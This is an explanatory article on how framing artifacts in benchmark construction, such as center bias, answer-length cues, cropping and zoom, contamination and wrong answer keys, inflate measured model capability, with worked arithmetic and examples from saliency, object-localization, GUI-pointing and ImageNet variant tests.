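# How framing artifacts in benchmark construction inflate measured model capability

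## What a framing artifact is and how it raises a score

A benchmark is a standardised test for AI systems. It consists of items, such as exam questions, pictures with a question attached or pieces of software to repair, and a rule for marking the responses. The score is usually the share of items a system gets right. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and broke each one down into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, for instance, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the reference answer. Nobody can observe the reasoning directly, so the score stands in for it. A benchmark's *intended skill* is the ability its makers say it measures.

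The items in a benchmark are a sample that people chose from a much larger set of possible items. People also decided where to place the camera, where to crop the image, how to word the four answers, and how much of a program to show. A *framing artifact* is a regularity that the capture, cropping, wording or scoping of test items introduces, and that helps predict the answer without the intended skill. A *shortcut* is any rule that gets items right without the intended skill, and framing artifacts are one of several sources of shortcuts.

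Three invented examples show how framing artifacts can vary. In an object recognition test, a model must point to the dog in a photograph. Photographers tend to center the dog, so a model that always points to the middle will often be right. In a multiple-choice test, a question about why bridges have gaps in their decks offers "to save steel", "to drain rain", "to reduce noise" and "to let the deck expand in hot weather without buckling". The question writer made the right option the longest to put it beyond dispute, so a model can pick it on length alone. In a computer security test, a model must name the line of code that contains a flaw. The test's maker cut each excerpt to run from five lines above the flaw to five lines below it, so the sixth line is always the right answer.

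The photograph is an example of *center bias*. The term describes datasets in which the relevant content tends to lie near the middle of the image, and also models that perform better on content placed there.

Evaluators need something to compare a score with. The *chance level* is the expected score of uniform random guessing, which is 25% on a question with four options. A *prior-only baseline* is the score of a fixed rule that ignores the item, such as "always point to the center" or "always pick the longest answer". This score can be far above chance. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the correct answer is "2" for more than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench, a test of spatial understanding from video. A *partial-input baseline* is the score a model reaches when the evaluator withholds an essential part of the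 item. It is called the *blind score* when a visual benchmark is run without its images, and the *choices-only score* when a multiple-choice test is run with only the answer options. A *reframing test* re-runs a model on items whose framing has changed but whose correct answer, or the rule that gives it, has not. *Pruning* means removing the items that a shortcut solves and scoring models on the rest.

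### Artifacts, contamination and wrong labels

Two other faults distort scores and often occur in the same benchmarks. *Contamination* means that a model saw the test items during training and can recall the answers. A *wrong label* is an error in the answer key, and marking a correct response as wrong has much the same effect. Writing new items by the same method would distinguish contamination from a framing artifact. Memorised answers would not help on the new items, but the artifact would reappear because the writers' habits produced it.

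A single dataset can have both framing artifacts and contamination. In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) audited a widely used collection of 21,417 genuine and 23,481 fake news articles. The genuine articles all came from one newswire and the fake ones from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. A classifier that saw only each article's subject label scored a perfect 1.000 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, because the two classes had no subject labels in common. This is an artifact of how the collection was built. The collection was also contaminated, since 19.4% of the test articles occurred word for word in the training data under the usual random split. When Verma removed the subject labels, the newswire's name and the duplicates, F1 fell only from 0.9935 to 0.9814. The publishers' house style still separated the classes. On an independently built collection,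 the same classifiers ranked true and false claims at close to chance, so very little of the original score reflected an ability to judge truth. As this case shows, an artifact need not be a single cue that someone can find and delete.

Wrong labels usually push the other way, since a capable model loses points for correct answers. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists check problems that models had apparently failed. In one case the marking program gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key had √6·P/18, which is the same quantity. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions, the score of GPT-5.6-Sol rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the audit. (The corrected figure covers the 116 questions that the physicists kept out of 202, so some of the rise may come from the change of questions.)

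Faulty marking can also be too generous. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audited SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, and found that about 30% of its tasks were broken. Some tests were so strict that they rejected working code, and others were so thin that they passed incomplete fixes. OpenAI had already dropped the benchmark's predecessor. Its *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* cited contamination, and also reported that at least 59.4% of the problems it audited, drawn from those that models often failed, had tests that reject correct solutions. Across 12 multiple-choice benchmarks, *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) found that models did better on items that appear online and worse on items with several writing errors. The effects of several faults can therefore partly cancel and leave a believable total score,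 so a believable total is not evidence that a benchmark is free of artifacts.

### The arithmetic of an inflated score

Suppose a shortcut settles a fraction f of the items and gets them right with accuracy a. On the rest, the model solves a fraction p by skill and guesses at the chance level c when skill fails. The score is

S = f·a + (1 − f)·(p + (1 − p)·c)

If f = 0.3, a = 0.9, p = 0.4 and c = 0.25, the shortcut contributes 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 to the score. On the remaining 70% of items, the model gets 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.55 right, which adds 0.7 × 0.55 = 0.385 and brings the score to 65.5%. Without the shortcut, the score would be 55%, provided that the items it covers are as hard as the others.

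The standard correction for guessing, (S − c)/(1 − c), turns chance performance into 0 and a perfect score into 1. *MuseBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand audiovisual art, uses this formula, and *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) reports that four of the six leaderboard benchmarks in one of its studies correct for guessing. The correction turns the uninflated score of 55% into 40%, which is the true skill, and the inflated score of 65.5% into 54%.

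The reason is visible once the two formulas are combined:

inferred skill = (1 − f)·p + f·(a − c)/(1 − c)

The reader gets a weighted average of the model's real skill and the shortcut's own chance-corrected accuracy, which is about 87% in this example. Correcting for chance takes out the luck and leaves the shortcut in. With f, a and c held at the same values, the error depends heavily on how good the model really is:

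| True skill p | Score without shortcut | Score with shortcut | Skill inferred after chance correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | 44.5% | 26% |
| 20% | 40% | 55% | 40% |
| 40% | 55% | 65.5% | 54% |
| 60% | 70% | 76% | 68% |
| 80% | 85% | 86.5% | 82% |

A model with 20% skill and the shortcut scores 55%, the same as a model with 40% skill and no shortcut. The inflation is largest for models that cannot do the task at all. It shrinks as skill grows and disappears at about 87%. Above that point, following the shortcut would lower a model's score.

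This assumes that the model uses the shortcut wherever it applies. If the model in the worked example used it on only half of those items and treated the other half like ordinary questions, the score would be 60.25% and the inferred skill 47%. So the size of the inflation depends on how often the model uses the shortcut, as well as on the test itself.

### Exploitable and exploited

This problem is older than machine learning. Psychologists call it the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's posture. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) groups such cases with failures of neural networks under the name *shortcut learning*. It describes rats that appeared to distinguish subtle colours on the walls of a maze, despite their poor colour vision, but were smelling the paint. It also describes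 a small neural network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but fell to random guessing once the researchers stopped tying shape to position, because it had learned the positions and nothing useful about shape.

Geirhos and colleagues showed that their network used the shortcut by changing the layout, which made its score collapse. Often the evidence is weaker, and an evaluator finds only that a simple rule, or a model with half of the input missing, does well on a benchmark. This shows that the benchmark is *exploitable*, meaning that a model could score well on it without the intended skill, but it doesn't show whether a given model has *exploited* the weakness. Brown and colleagues, for example, train a text-only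 model on part of a visual test and score it on the remainder, which they describe as an audit of "the data, not a model".

A dataset can contain an artifact that a model doesn't rely on, as Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) showed in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They studied natural language inference, in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows, contradicts the premise or does neither. On SNLI, a standard dataset, a model given only the hypothesis was right 70% of the time, so the data was exploitable. A model given both sentences reached 91%. They then took SNLI items that simple models had solved, kept the hypothesis and rewrote the premise so that a different answer became correct. A model relying on the hypothesis alone would have repeated its old answer and been wrong. The full model got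 between 76% and 90% right for five of the six kinds of change, but only 42% when the correct answer changed from neutral to the hypothesis following. Srikanth and Rudinger called partial-input baselines "agnostic warning signs" because they show that a dataset can be exploited, but not whether a full model exploits it.

*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended their approach to more tasks and datasets and found that models given the full input may still rely on such cues, depending on the task and the data. In a study of newer models, *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024) trained simple classifiers on words and word pairs from nineteen benchmarks. On several benchmarks, the classifiers predicted the right answer well above chance. Some language models did better on the items that the classifiers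 could predict. Others showed little or no difference, and the researchers call their evidence of exploitation inconclusive.

Success on partial input can also involve real knowledge. Balepur and colleagues give the example of a question whose options are a soda can, Styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model that sees only the options might choose the can because it is the only drink, or it might work out that the missing question is probably about recycling and answer that. A choices-only score counts both the same, although the second is much closer to what the test's makers wanted.

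A weakness in a benchmark can matter even if a model has not exploited it. The blogger shash42 argues in *What does your benchmark actually measure?* that once people treat a benchmark as a measure of progress, developers and training procedures both tend toward the easiest way to raise the score. A shortcut that nobody uses at launch may be in use a year later. Comparisons between models then become unreliable too, since one model may lead only because it relies on the shortcut more. This argument seems right, and it justifies fixing an exploitable test early, but not subtracting points from a particular model that nobody has checked.

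### When the score is evidence of danger

On an ordinary benchmark, inflation mostly misleads buyers and researchers about which model is better. It can have more serious consequences in a *dangerous-capability evaluation*. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes this as a test of whether a system is approaching a capability threshold that "unlocks severe harm". Evaluators usually cannot run the harmful act itself, so they measure performance on proxy tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies and governments partly rely on such evaluations for highly consequential decisions about releasing models. If the threshold in the worked example were an inferred skill of 50%, inflation would push a model with a true skill of 40% over it.

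The literature on these tests focuses mainly on the opposite error, underestimating ability. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, point out that a failed test proves little, because better prompting or tools might have brought the ability out. They argue that a passed test sets a lower bound on ability, since the system has performed the task. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) also recommends treating results as lower bounds. This is sound when a system passes by doing the dangerous task itself. But a score on proxy questions sets a lower bound on the dangerous skill only if the intended skill produced the score, not if the system exploited an artifact. A system that exploited one can do at least as well on items built the same way, but its dangerous skill may be below the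 supposed lower bound.

In *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) present a formal model that places tests on a scale of severity and estimates a system's danger as the highest level at which it passes any test. They explicitly assume that a system fails every test above its true level, so the estimate can be too low but never too high. Without that assumption, one severe test with a usable shortcut is enough to set the whole estimate, because the estimator takes the maximum and ignores failures on less severe tests. Weak systems are the most likely to trigger this false alarm, since they gain the most from a shortcut.

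## Center bias in tests of where things are

Center bias can inflate scores on any test of location, such as where an object is in a photograph, where a person will look, or where to click on a screen. It has two main causes. Photographers tend to center their subjects, which is known as *photographer bias*, and viewers tend to look at the center of a picture first. Jia and Bruce (2020) suggest in *Revisiting Saliency Metrics* that photographer bias may be the main cause of center bias in gaze data. They also list viewing strategy, the starting position of the eyes and biases in eye movement as possible causes.

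Photographer bias can affect any test made from ordinary photographs, while viewing habits matter only in tests of gaze. In gaze tests the two effects add up, and gaze researchers have developed the most careful ways of measuring the combined effect.

### Predicting where people look

A gaze prediction model, usually called a *saliency model*, gives every pixel in a picture a value for how likely people are to look at it. Researchers compare the resulting map with *fixations*, the points where viewers' eyes came to rest. For MIT300, a long-standing benchmark, 39 people looked at each of 300 pictures for two seconds, typically making four to six fixations per picture.

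The most common score is the *area under the curve*, or AUC. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues, 2016) describes how to compute it. The evaluator picks a threshold, keeps the saliency map's pixels with values above it, and records the share of all fixations that fall in the kept region and the share of unfixated pixels that do. Lowering the threshold step by step traces a curve of the first share against the second, and AUC is the area under that curve. It equals the probability that the map has a higher value at a randomly chosen fixated point than at a randomly chosen unfixated one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

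A map that marks only the center scores well because the unfixated points are random pixels from the whole picture. Suppose the central quarter of the picture receives 60% of the fixations, and a map marks that quarter as high and everything else as low. A fixated point lands in the high region 60% of the time, and a random pixel lands there 25% of the time. With ties counted as half, AUC is 0.5 + (0.60 − 0.25)/2 = 0.675, even though the map is the same for every picture.

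On MIT300, Bylinskii and colleagues found that a smooth central blob scored 0.78, nearly as high as the 0.80 for a map made from one viewer's fixations. Even a map of the fixations on another, randomly chosen picture scored 0.68.

In *shuffled AUC*, the evaluator instead draws the negatives from places that people fixated in other pictures, and most of those places are also near the middle. In the example above, 60% of the negatives now fall in the central quarter, the same share as for the real fixations, and AUC becomes 0.5 + (0.60 − 0.60)/2 = 0.5. A central blob captures fixations and negatives at the same rate at every threshold, so the center baseline drops to chance. Bylinskii and colleagues measured it at 0.51.

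AUC and shuffled AUC can give quite different impressions of the same model. DeepGaze I, an early deep-learning model, reused a network trained to recognise objects. *Deep Gaze I* (Kümmerer, Theis and Bethge, 2014) reported an AUC of 84.40% on the MIT benchmark, against 82.57% for the best earlier model and 78.31% for the center baseline. The model scored 34.4 points above chance, but the center baseline, which ignores the image, achieved 82% of that gain (28.3 points). On shuffled AUC, DeepGaze I reached 71.69%, the best earlier model 67.90% and the center baseline 50%.

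To do well on both metrics, Kümmerer and colleagues had to produce two sets of maps, one with the center tendency built in for AUC and one without it for shuffled AUC. This points to a serious objection: people do look at the center, so a gaze model should predict that, yet shuffled AUC penalizes models that do. If a photograph has a dog at the left edge, most viewers will look at the dog, and some will also glance at the middle. A map that covers both is the better forecast, but shuffled AUC takes most of its negatives from the middle. The map's raised values there cause more negatives to outrank the fixations on the dog, so a map of the dog alone can score higher.

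Jia and Bruce add that shuffled AUC may favor "anti-center" maps, which shift predictions toward the edges. Their alternative takes the negatives for each picture from the pictures whose fixation patterns differ most from its own. This still penalizes a central blob, but the negatives are less likely to fall where people looked.

Whether predicting the center of an image counts as a shortcut depends on what the test is meant to measure. Someone placing a warning on a poster needs to know where people will look, for whatever reason, so a model that leaves out their tendency to look at the center will be less useful. Someone studying which contents of a picture attract the eye should give no credit for a prediction that only favors the center. Plain AUC suits the first purpose and shuffled AUC is closer to the second, but neither shows how much a model adds beyond the center tendency.

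*Information gain* does show this. It compares the probability that the model gave to each fixated place with the probability that a baseline gave it:

IG = (1/N) · Σ [log₂ p_model(xᵢ) − log₂ p_baseline(xᵢ)]

Here x₁ to x_N are the fixations, and the baseline is usually a map of the center tendency. Suppose there are four fixations, to which the model assigns probabilities of 0.08, 0.04, 0.05 and 0.04, and the center map assigns 0.02, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.08. The differences in log₂ are 2, 1, 0 and −1, so the information gain is 2/4 = 0.5 bits per fixation. The last difference is negative because that fixation was near the center, where the model assigned too little probability.

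A copy of the center map scores exactly 0. A uniform map, which leaves out the center tendency, scored −1.24 bits on MIT300. Leaving out the tendency therefore lowers a model's score, but including it alone doesn't raise the score above 0, which answers the objection to shuffled AUC. The drawback is that the maps must be sensible probability distributions. The single viewer's map that did so well on AUC scored −8.49 bits because it gave almost no probability to many places where other people looked.

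Progress looks less complete when measured by information gain. The eDN model had an AUC of 81.92%, only a few points behind DeepGaze I, but it captured only 34% of the available information gain, while DeepGaze I captured 56%. Kümmerer and colleagues estimated the available gain from how well viewers predict one another.

The center tendency also differs between datasets. In *Modeling Saliency Dataset Bias*, Kümmerer, Khanuja and Bethge (2025) compared five large gaze datasets, building each picture's center baseline from the fixations on all the other pictures in its dataset. A model trained on one dataset and tested on another had over 40% less information gain than a model trained on all five. Training on all four datasets other than the test one still left 58% of that gap.

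They then built a model in which fewer than 20 of more than 26,000 parameters could differ between datasets. These covered the center bias, the sizes of the features that attract gaze, how strongly some things stand out over others, and how widely fixations scatter. Refitting only these parameters to a new dataset closed 76% of the remaining gap, and about 50 pictures were nearly enough for this. Center bias and feature size contributed about equally and accounted for much of the improvement. So a good part of the apparent failure to predict gaze in new pictures came from not matching these properties of the particular dataset.

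Their results also show that similar AUCs can come with very different information gains. Their best model had an AUC of 0.894 on MIT300 and 0.885 on CAT2000, another benchmark, but its information gains were 1.246 and 0.493 bits. UNISAL, an older model, had an AUC of 0.860 on CAT2000 and an information gain of only 0.032 bits, so its predictions were barely better than the dataset's own center map.

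### Finding objects after training on labels alone

The objection about gaze is weaker when the task is to find an object. A dog's location in an image doesn't depend on where people look, and a box in the middle that happens to cover the dog is not evidence that the model can find dogs.

In *weakly supervised object localization*, a model trains on pictures with labels such as "duck" but no locations, and then has to mark where the duck is. The standard method is *class activation mapping*, or CAM, which turns the internal activations of an image classifier into a map of the regions that count most toward the label. These regions often cover only part of the object, such as the head, so later methods tried to spread the map over the whole object. The reported gains were large. On CUB, a collection of bird photographs, the published accuracy rose from 49.4% for CAM to 62.3%.

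Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, tested CAM and five later methods under the same conditions. They added a baseline with no learning at all, a round Gaussian blob in the middle of the picture. For a picture of height H and width W, its value at row i and column j is

s(i, j) = exp(−[(i − H/2)² + (j − W/2)²] / (2σ²))

The baseline sets σ to 1, but this doesn't affect the result because the evaluation tries all thresholds and reports either the best result or an average. Any threshold turns the blob into a centered disc, and the tightest box around a disc is a square. In effect, the baseline finds the best size for a square and puts that square in the middle of every picture.

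For ImageNet and CUB, the score is the percentage of pictures in which the predicted box matches the true one. A match means that the area the boxes share is at least half of the area they cover together. OpenImages has outlines of the objects, so there the score is an average precision, which measures how well the map ranks the object's pixels above the background. These are the averages over three network architectures:

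| Method | ImageNet | CUB | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center baseline | 52.5 | 59.7 | 45.8 |
| CAM | 63.5 | 68.8 | 59.1 |
| Hide-and-seek | 63.4 | 70.7 | 57.8 |
| ACoL | 62.1 | 68.2 | 58.4 |
| SPG | 63.5 | 66.0 | 58.6 |
| ADL | 62.1 | 70.8 | 58.2 |
| CutMix | 63.8 | 68.4 | 59.5 |
| Trained on a few marked locations | 66.3 | 92.0 | 68.7 |

Choe and colleagues concluded that the five later methods had brought no major improvement over CAM. The best gained 0.2 points on average. The progress had been illusory because earlier papers used different thresholds and training settings, and tuned their methods on pictures with marked locations, in some cases on the test set itself. Center bias was not the cause. When Choe and colleagues trained a simple model directly on the few marked pictures they allowed for tuning, it beat all six methods.

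The center baseline puts reported gains in perspective, because researchers were competing over differences of a few points on tests where a fixed square gets about 50. On ImageNet, where CAM scores 63.5 and the square 52.5, the totals set only a lower limit on how often CAM succeeds when the square fails. If CAM succeeded on every picture that the square got right, it must also have succeeded on 11 of the other 47.5 in every hundred, or 23% of them. If it missed some of the pictures the square got right, its success rate on the others was higher. The 11-point gap is therefore not a measure of CAM's real ability, since CAM may well find many centered objects by skill. A separate score for the pictures on which the square fails would show CAM's success rate on them directly.

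When Choe and colleagues trained the methods on CUB with randomly chosen settings, 66% of the resulting models did worse than the center baseline. The journal version, *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020), attributes a similar result to most of the birds being in the center of the picture. That version also changed the scoring, which on ImageNet now averages over looser and stricter definitions of a match. The center baseline there fell to 48.9 and CAM only to 62.4, so the gap widened. Again, no later method beat CAM overall. GC-Net, a newly added method, scored 48.3 with one of the three architectures, slightly below the center baseline.

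*On Label Granularity and Object Localization* (Cole, Wilber and colleagues, 2022) accepts the conclusion and cites it as a reason to build a more varied dataset. On that dataset, training CAM with labels broader than species raised its score by 5.1 points, and the paper found that the choice of label mattered much more than the choice of method.

### Pointing and clicking

Current tests of the same skill ask general-purpose models to give the coordinates of a point. *PointArena* (2025) introduced Point-Bench, which has 982 pairs of a picture and an instruction such as "Point to the leftmost tree in the image." Annotators outlined the correct region or regions for each instruction. A response counts as correct if it has the right number of points and every region contains one.

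The main published results do not include a center-click baseline. The chart in *PointArena* and the table in *MolmoPoint* (2026) compare models with humans. In the *MolmoPoint* table, humans score 89.1% and Poivre-7B, a strong earlier model, scores 67.5%. Without the baseline, it is hard to tell how much of that 67.5% took any skill, though most of it may have. Annotators kept a question only if no more than one of three models got it right, which probably removed many pictures with a single obvious subject in the middle. About a fifth of the test consists of counting questions, and a single central click fails whenever the answer needs several points. This is a guess, but the makers of the test could check it by counting how many of the outlined regions cover the middle pixel.

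The middle of a screenshot is usually a poor guess for where the target is. *PointerBench* (2026) tests clicking in spreadsheets, text documents and 100 professional applications. In the professional applications, targets cluster around menus and toolbars near the top of the screen, and their median area is only 0.129% of the screen. Even if targets of that size covered one spot twenty times as often as the average spot, always clicking there would succeed on only about 2.6% of items. A fixed guess works far better for birds that fill much of the frame.

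*GUI-Primitives* (Jahin and Parvez, 2026) groups its 994 items into pairs to avoid rewarding a fixed preference for any element. The two items in a pair share a screenshot, but a small change in the instruction, such as "left" to "right", makes a different element the correct target. A model that always clicks the most central element gets one item right and the other wrong, so it never solves a pair. Unlike shuffled AUC, this design does not penalize a model for clicking the center when the answer is there.

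To check for shortcuts, Jahin and Parvez ran one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on a blank canvas, though they did not test a center click. The model's score fell from 22.0% to 6.5%, a blind score it could reach only by guessing where targets tend to be. With a screenshot from a different item of the same type, it scored 14.8%. Jahin and Parvez take both drops as a sign that the test works as intended, but the second is less reassuring than they suggest, because the model kept two-thirds of its score with the wrong screenshot. One possible reason is that most of the screenshots are computer-generated and share a layout style.

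Models can also have their own location biases, which need not favor the center. In *ScreenHaystack*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a reframing test by placing the same icons at each point of a 40 × 40 grid on ten screenshots. All five models were less accurate in some regions, but the regions differed. Qwen3-VL-32B was weak in a band near the middle of the screen, while GTA1-7B and UI-TARS-1.5-7B were weaker toward the right.

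A further test used ScreenSpot-Pro, an existing benchmark of professional software, and shifted each screenshot so that the part pushed off one edge reappeared at the opposite edge. Moving targets into a model's weak regions lowered its score by 17.6 points on average, and moving them out raised it by 8.1. Other kinds of shifts changed the score by less than one point, so the shifting itself did not cause these changes. A model's score on a fixed set of screenshots therefore depends partly on whether the targets lie where that model is strong.

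Uneven training data is one likely cause. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on artificial examples that left out one area of the screen, it scored 77.4% on a test covering the whole screen, compared with about 95% when the gap involved only the horizontal or only the vertical position. A center-click baseline would not detect this problem, because it measures where a test puts its targets, not where a model can find them.

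## Cropping and zoom in image recognition tests

In a recognition test, a model has to identify the object in a picture but not locate it, so it gains nothing by guessing the middle. Center bias can still affect the score because evaluators usually crop each picture before the model receives it.

ImageNet, the best-known of these tests, has 50,000 photographs for models to sort into 1,000 classes. In the standard preprocessing, the evaluator resizes each photograph so that its shorter side is 256 pixels, then crops it to the central 224 × 224 pixels. The model receives only this square. A 500 × 375 photograph, for example, shrinks to 341 × 256 pixels. The crop then removes 16 pixels each from the top and bottom and almost 59 from each side, which leaves 57% of the picture. A 16:9 phone photograph keeps only 43%.

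This procedure assumes that the labelled object is near the center and a suitable size at this zoom. On ImageNet, both assumptions mostly hold. *Corner Cases* (Fatima, Jung and Keuper, 2025) found that most labelled objects are close to the center and that they fill about half of the frame on average. Cutting off the margins therefore has little effect on accuracy. *Going deeper with Image Transformers* (2021) compared the usual crop with the largest central square that fits in the picture, and the ImageNet accuracy of four models changed by only 0.1 to 0.3 points.

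The apparent size of objects matters more. In *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* (2019), the accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used network, rose from 77.0% to 78.4% when the test crop grew from 224 to 288 pixels, with no change to the network itself. Objects look larger in training than in testing under the usual settings, and the bigger crop reduced this mismatch.

### One picture, 324 framings

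In *ImageNet-Hard*, Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) measured how much image recognition depends on the choice of a single framing. They resized each picture to 36 sizes, with the shorter side between 10 and 1,024 pixels. At each size, they divided the picture into a 3 × 3 grid and cut a 224 × 224 pixel square around the center of each cell, padding any square that extended past the picture's edge. This gave 36 × 9 = 324 framings per picture.

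The study tested six classifiers on every framing. The oldest was AlexNet, from 2012, and the strongest was CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. Besides ImageNet, the tests included ImageNet-A, photographs that earlier networks had misclassified, and ObjectNet, which varies the background, rotation and viewpoint of objects. A picture counted as solved if the model labelled at least one framing correctly.

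With the standard crop, ResNet-50 classified 75.75% of ImageNet images correctly. With the best framing of each image, it reached 96.78%, and AlexNet rose from 56.16% to 90.03%. Among models trained on ImageNet, ViT-B/32 scored highest, at 98.91%, when a second set of accepted labels was added to the original ones. Taesiri and colleagues suggest that much of the progress since AlexNet may have come from networks learning where to zoom rather than from better descriptions of what is in the image.

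These totals should be compared with chance. A guesser that names a different class on each of 324 tries will find the right one of 1,000 classes for 32.4% of pictures. It will always succeed on ImageNet-A, which has 200 classes, and on ObjectNet, which also has fewer than 324. CLIP's 98.45% on ImageNet-A is below that guesser's 100%. A guesser that picks at random and may repeat classes still gets about 28% with 1,000 classes and 80% with 200. A best-of-324 score on the smaller label sets is therefore almost useless as a measure of skill.

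Luck explains much less on ImageNet itself. Taesiri and colleagues repeated the test with only the 36 most useful framings for each model and dataset, which lowers the score expected from guessing to 3.6%. ResNet-50 still reached 94.46%. Taesiri and colleagues used the correct answers to choose the framings, which somewhat inflates ResNet-50's score, but not by enough to explain the gap.

A correct label also doesn't prove that the model recognised the object. When Taesiri and colleagues covered the main objects and kept the backgrounds, ViT-B/32 labelled 13.38% of pictures correctly with the standard crop and 45.23% with the best framing.

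The larger difficulty for their theory is that picking the best framing requires already knowing the answer. Averaging predictions over all the zoomed-in crops doesn't require this, but it raised accuracy only to 77.30% for ResNet-50 and 56.98% for AlexNet. AlexNet labels 90% of pictures correctly under at least one framing, but it cannot identify which framing that is. Much of the improvement in newer networks may well come from finding the right region. That would make finding the region part of recognising things in a cluttered scene, and a shortcut only when the region is always in the same place.

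### Small objects in the middle

On ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, the right region often is in the same place. Taesiri and colleagues scored ResNet-50 separately at each of the nine positions, allowing it the best zoom at each one. The center did best on every dataset. Moving from the center to the worst position cost about 25 points on ImageNet-A and 23 on ObjectNet, but only about 1 to 5 points on the other datasets, including ImageNet. Chance helps every position here, so the many tries matter less than they do for the totals. (The researchers had first dropped redundant framings, and the positions may not all have kept the same number of zooms.)

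ImageNet's gap is small even though its objects are also centered, probably because they take up more of the frame. An object that fills half of the frame extends into most of the nine crops, while a small object in the middle appears only in the central one. Li, Li and colleagues (2021) found in *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* that many objects in ImageNet-A take up a much smaller part of the picture than those in ImageNet and have more clutter around them.

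Enlarging a picture and keeping only the middle magnifies an object at the center and removes the clutter around it. Applying this same crop to every image raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-A from 0.09% to 14.58%. Taking ViT-B/32's most confident answer across zoomed-in crops raised its accuracy from 9.64% to 24.69%. Robust ViT, which unlike ViT-B/32 was trained for robustness, scored about the same, at 24.1%.

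A new model could score higher on ImageNet-A or ObjectNet because it gives more weight to the middle of the picture, or because its makers changed the crop. People usually attribute a higher score to better recognition of odd-looking objects on ImageNet-A and of objects in odd poses on ObjectNet, but the score alone can't show which of these caused the gain.

The jump may also be explained by how ImageNet-A was built. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, started with a large pool of pictures, including 81,413 of dragonflies. They ran two ResNet-50 networks on ten crops of each picture and deleted the picture if any crop produced the right answer, or if either network gave the right answer more than 15% confidence. That left 8,925 dragonfly pictures. A second filter, which limited how often the same mistake could appear, left 1,452, from which people chose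 80. ResNet-50 scores near zero on ImageNet-A because of this selection, so almost any change of framing was bound to raise its score.

Other changes of framing give a rough idea of how much the selection contributes. In the comparison by Taesiri and colleagues, ResNet-50 initially scored 0.21%. Taking its most confident answer across several crops raised this to 2.43% with the traditional ten crops, 2.79% with zoomed-out crops, 3.04% with crops at a fixed scale of 224 pixels, and 16.11% with zoomed-in crops. The first three results suggest that escaping the filter adds two or three points, though this may be an underestimate because zooming out also makes small objects harder to recognise. ViT-B/32, which was not used in the selection, gained 15 points from zooming in, almost as much as ResNet-50.

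The filter may even have created the artifact. Hendrycks and colleagues used it to remove pictures that models could solve with simple cues, but deleting every picture that a network could solve at the usual scale would have favored pictures with objects too small for that scale.

Zoom accounts for only part of the difficulty. When Li and colleagues used an object detector to find candidate regions before classifying them, the accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a stronger network, rose from 38.09% to 45.74%. They then cropped the objects by hand so the classifiers didn't have to find them, but the classifiers still did far worse than people.

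*Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) reports that models scored 20 to 30 points higher on ObjectNet when they received only the box around the object instead of the full picture. For bananas, accuracy rose from 26.88% to 70.3%. The models still scored well below their ImageNet results. Zooming in without knowing the object's location also helps less on ObjectNet. Enlarging the center raised the scores of the ImageNet-trained models, but averaging over zoomed-in crops from all nine positions lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 36.18% to 34.22%.

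Taesiri and colleagues built a new test, ImageNet-Hard, to rule out zoom as an explanation. They kept only pictures that CLIP had misclassified in all 324 framings, then discarded many with doubtful labels, which left 10,980 pictures. The best model they tried scored 39.00% on ImageNet-Hard, compared with 88.40% on ImageNet.

ImageNet-Hard has the same selection problem as ImageNet-A, except that its images were chosen from CLIP's failures instead of ResNet-50's. CLIP scores 1.86% on ImageNet-Hard, below AlexNet's 7.34%, although it beats AlexNet by almost 70 points on ImageNet-A. A test made from one model's failures can't rank that model fairly against others. The researchers also estimate that 14.7% of the remaining labels are wrong, so part of the test's difficulty comes from label errors.

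### CLIP and objects near the edge

Zooming to the center lowered CLIP's scores on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, which Taesiri and colleagues took as a sign that CLIP already zooms internally. Such zooming could help CLIP with a small object in the middle of an image but still leave it poor at noticing one near the edge. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (Chew, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 CLIP-family models for this weakness.

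Chew and colleagues' first test used 418 photographs from What'sUp, a dataset about spatial relations. Each picture shows an object such as a pot or a dog on, under, left of or right of a table, chair or armchair. They treated the 105 "on" pictures as the center group and the other 313 as off-center. In the "on" pictures, the smaller object was on average 6% of the picture's diagonal from the middle, compared with 19% to 27% for the other relations. The models had to choose what was in the picture from four options: the object alone, the furniture alone, both together (the correct answer) or something unrelated. They didn't have to name the relation.

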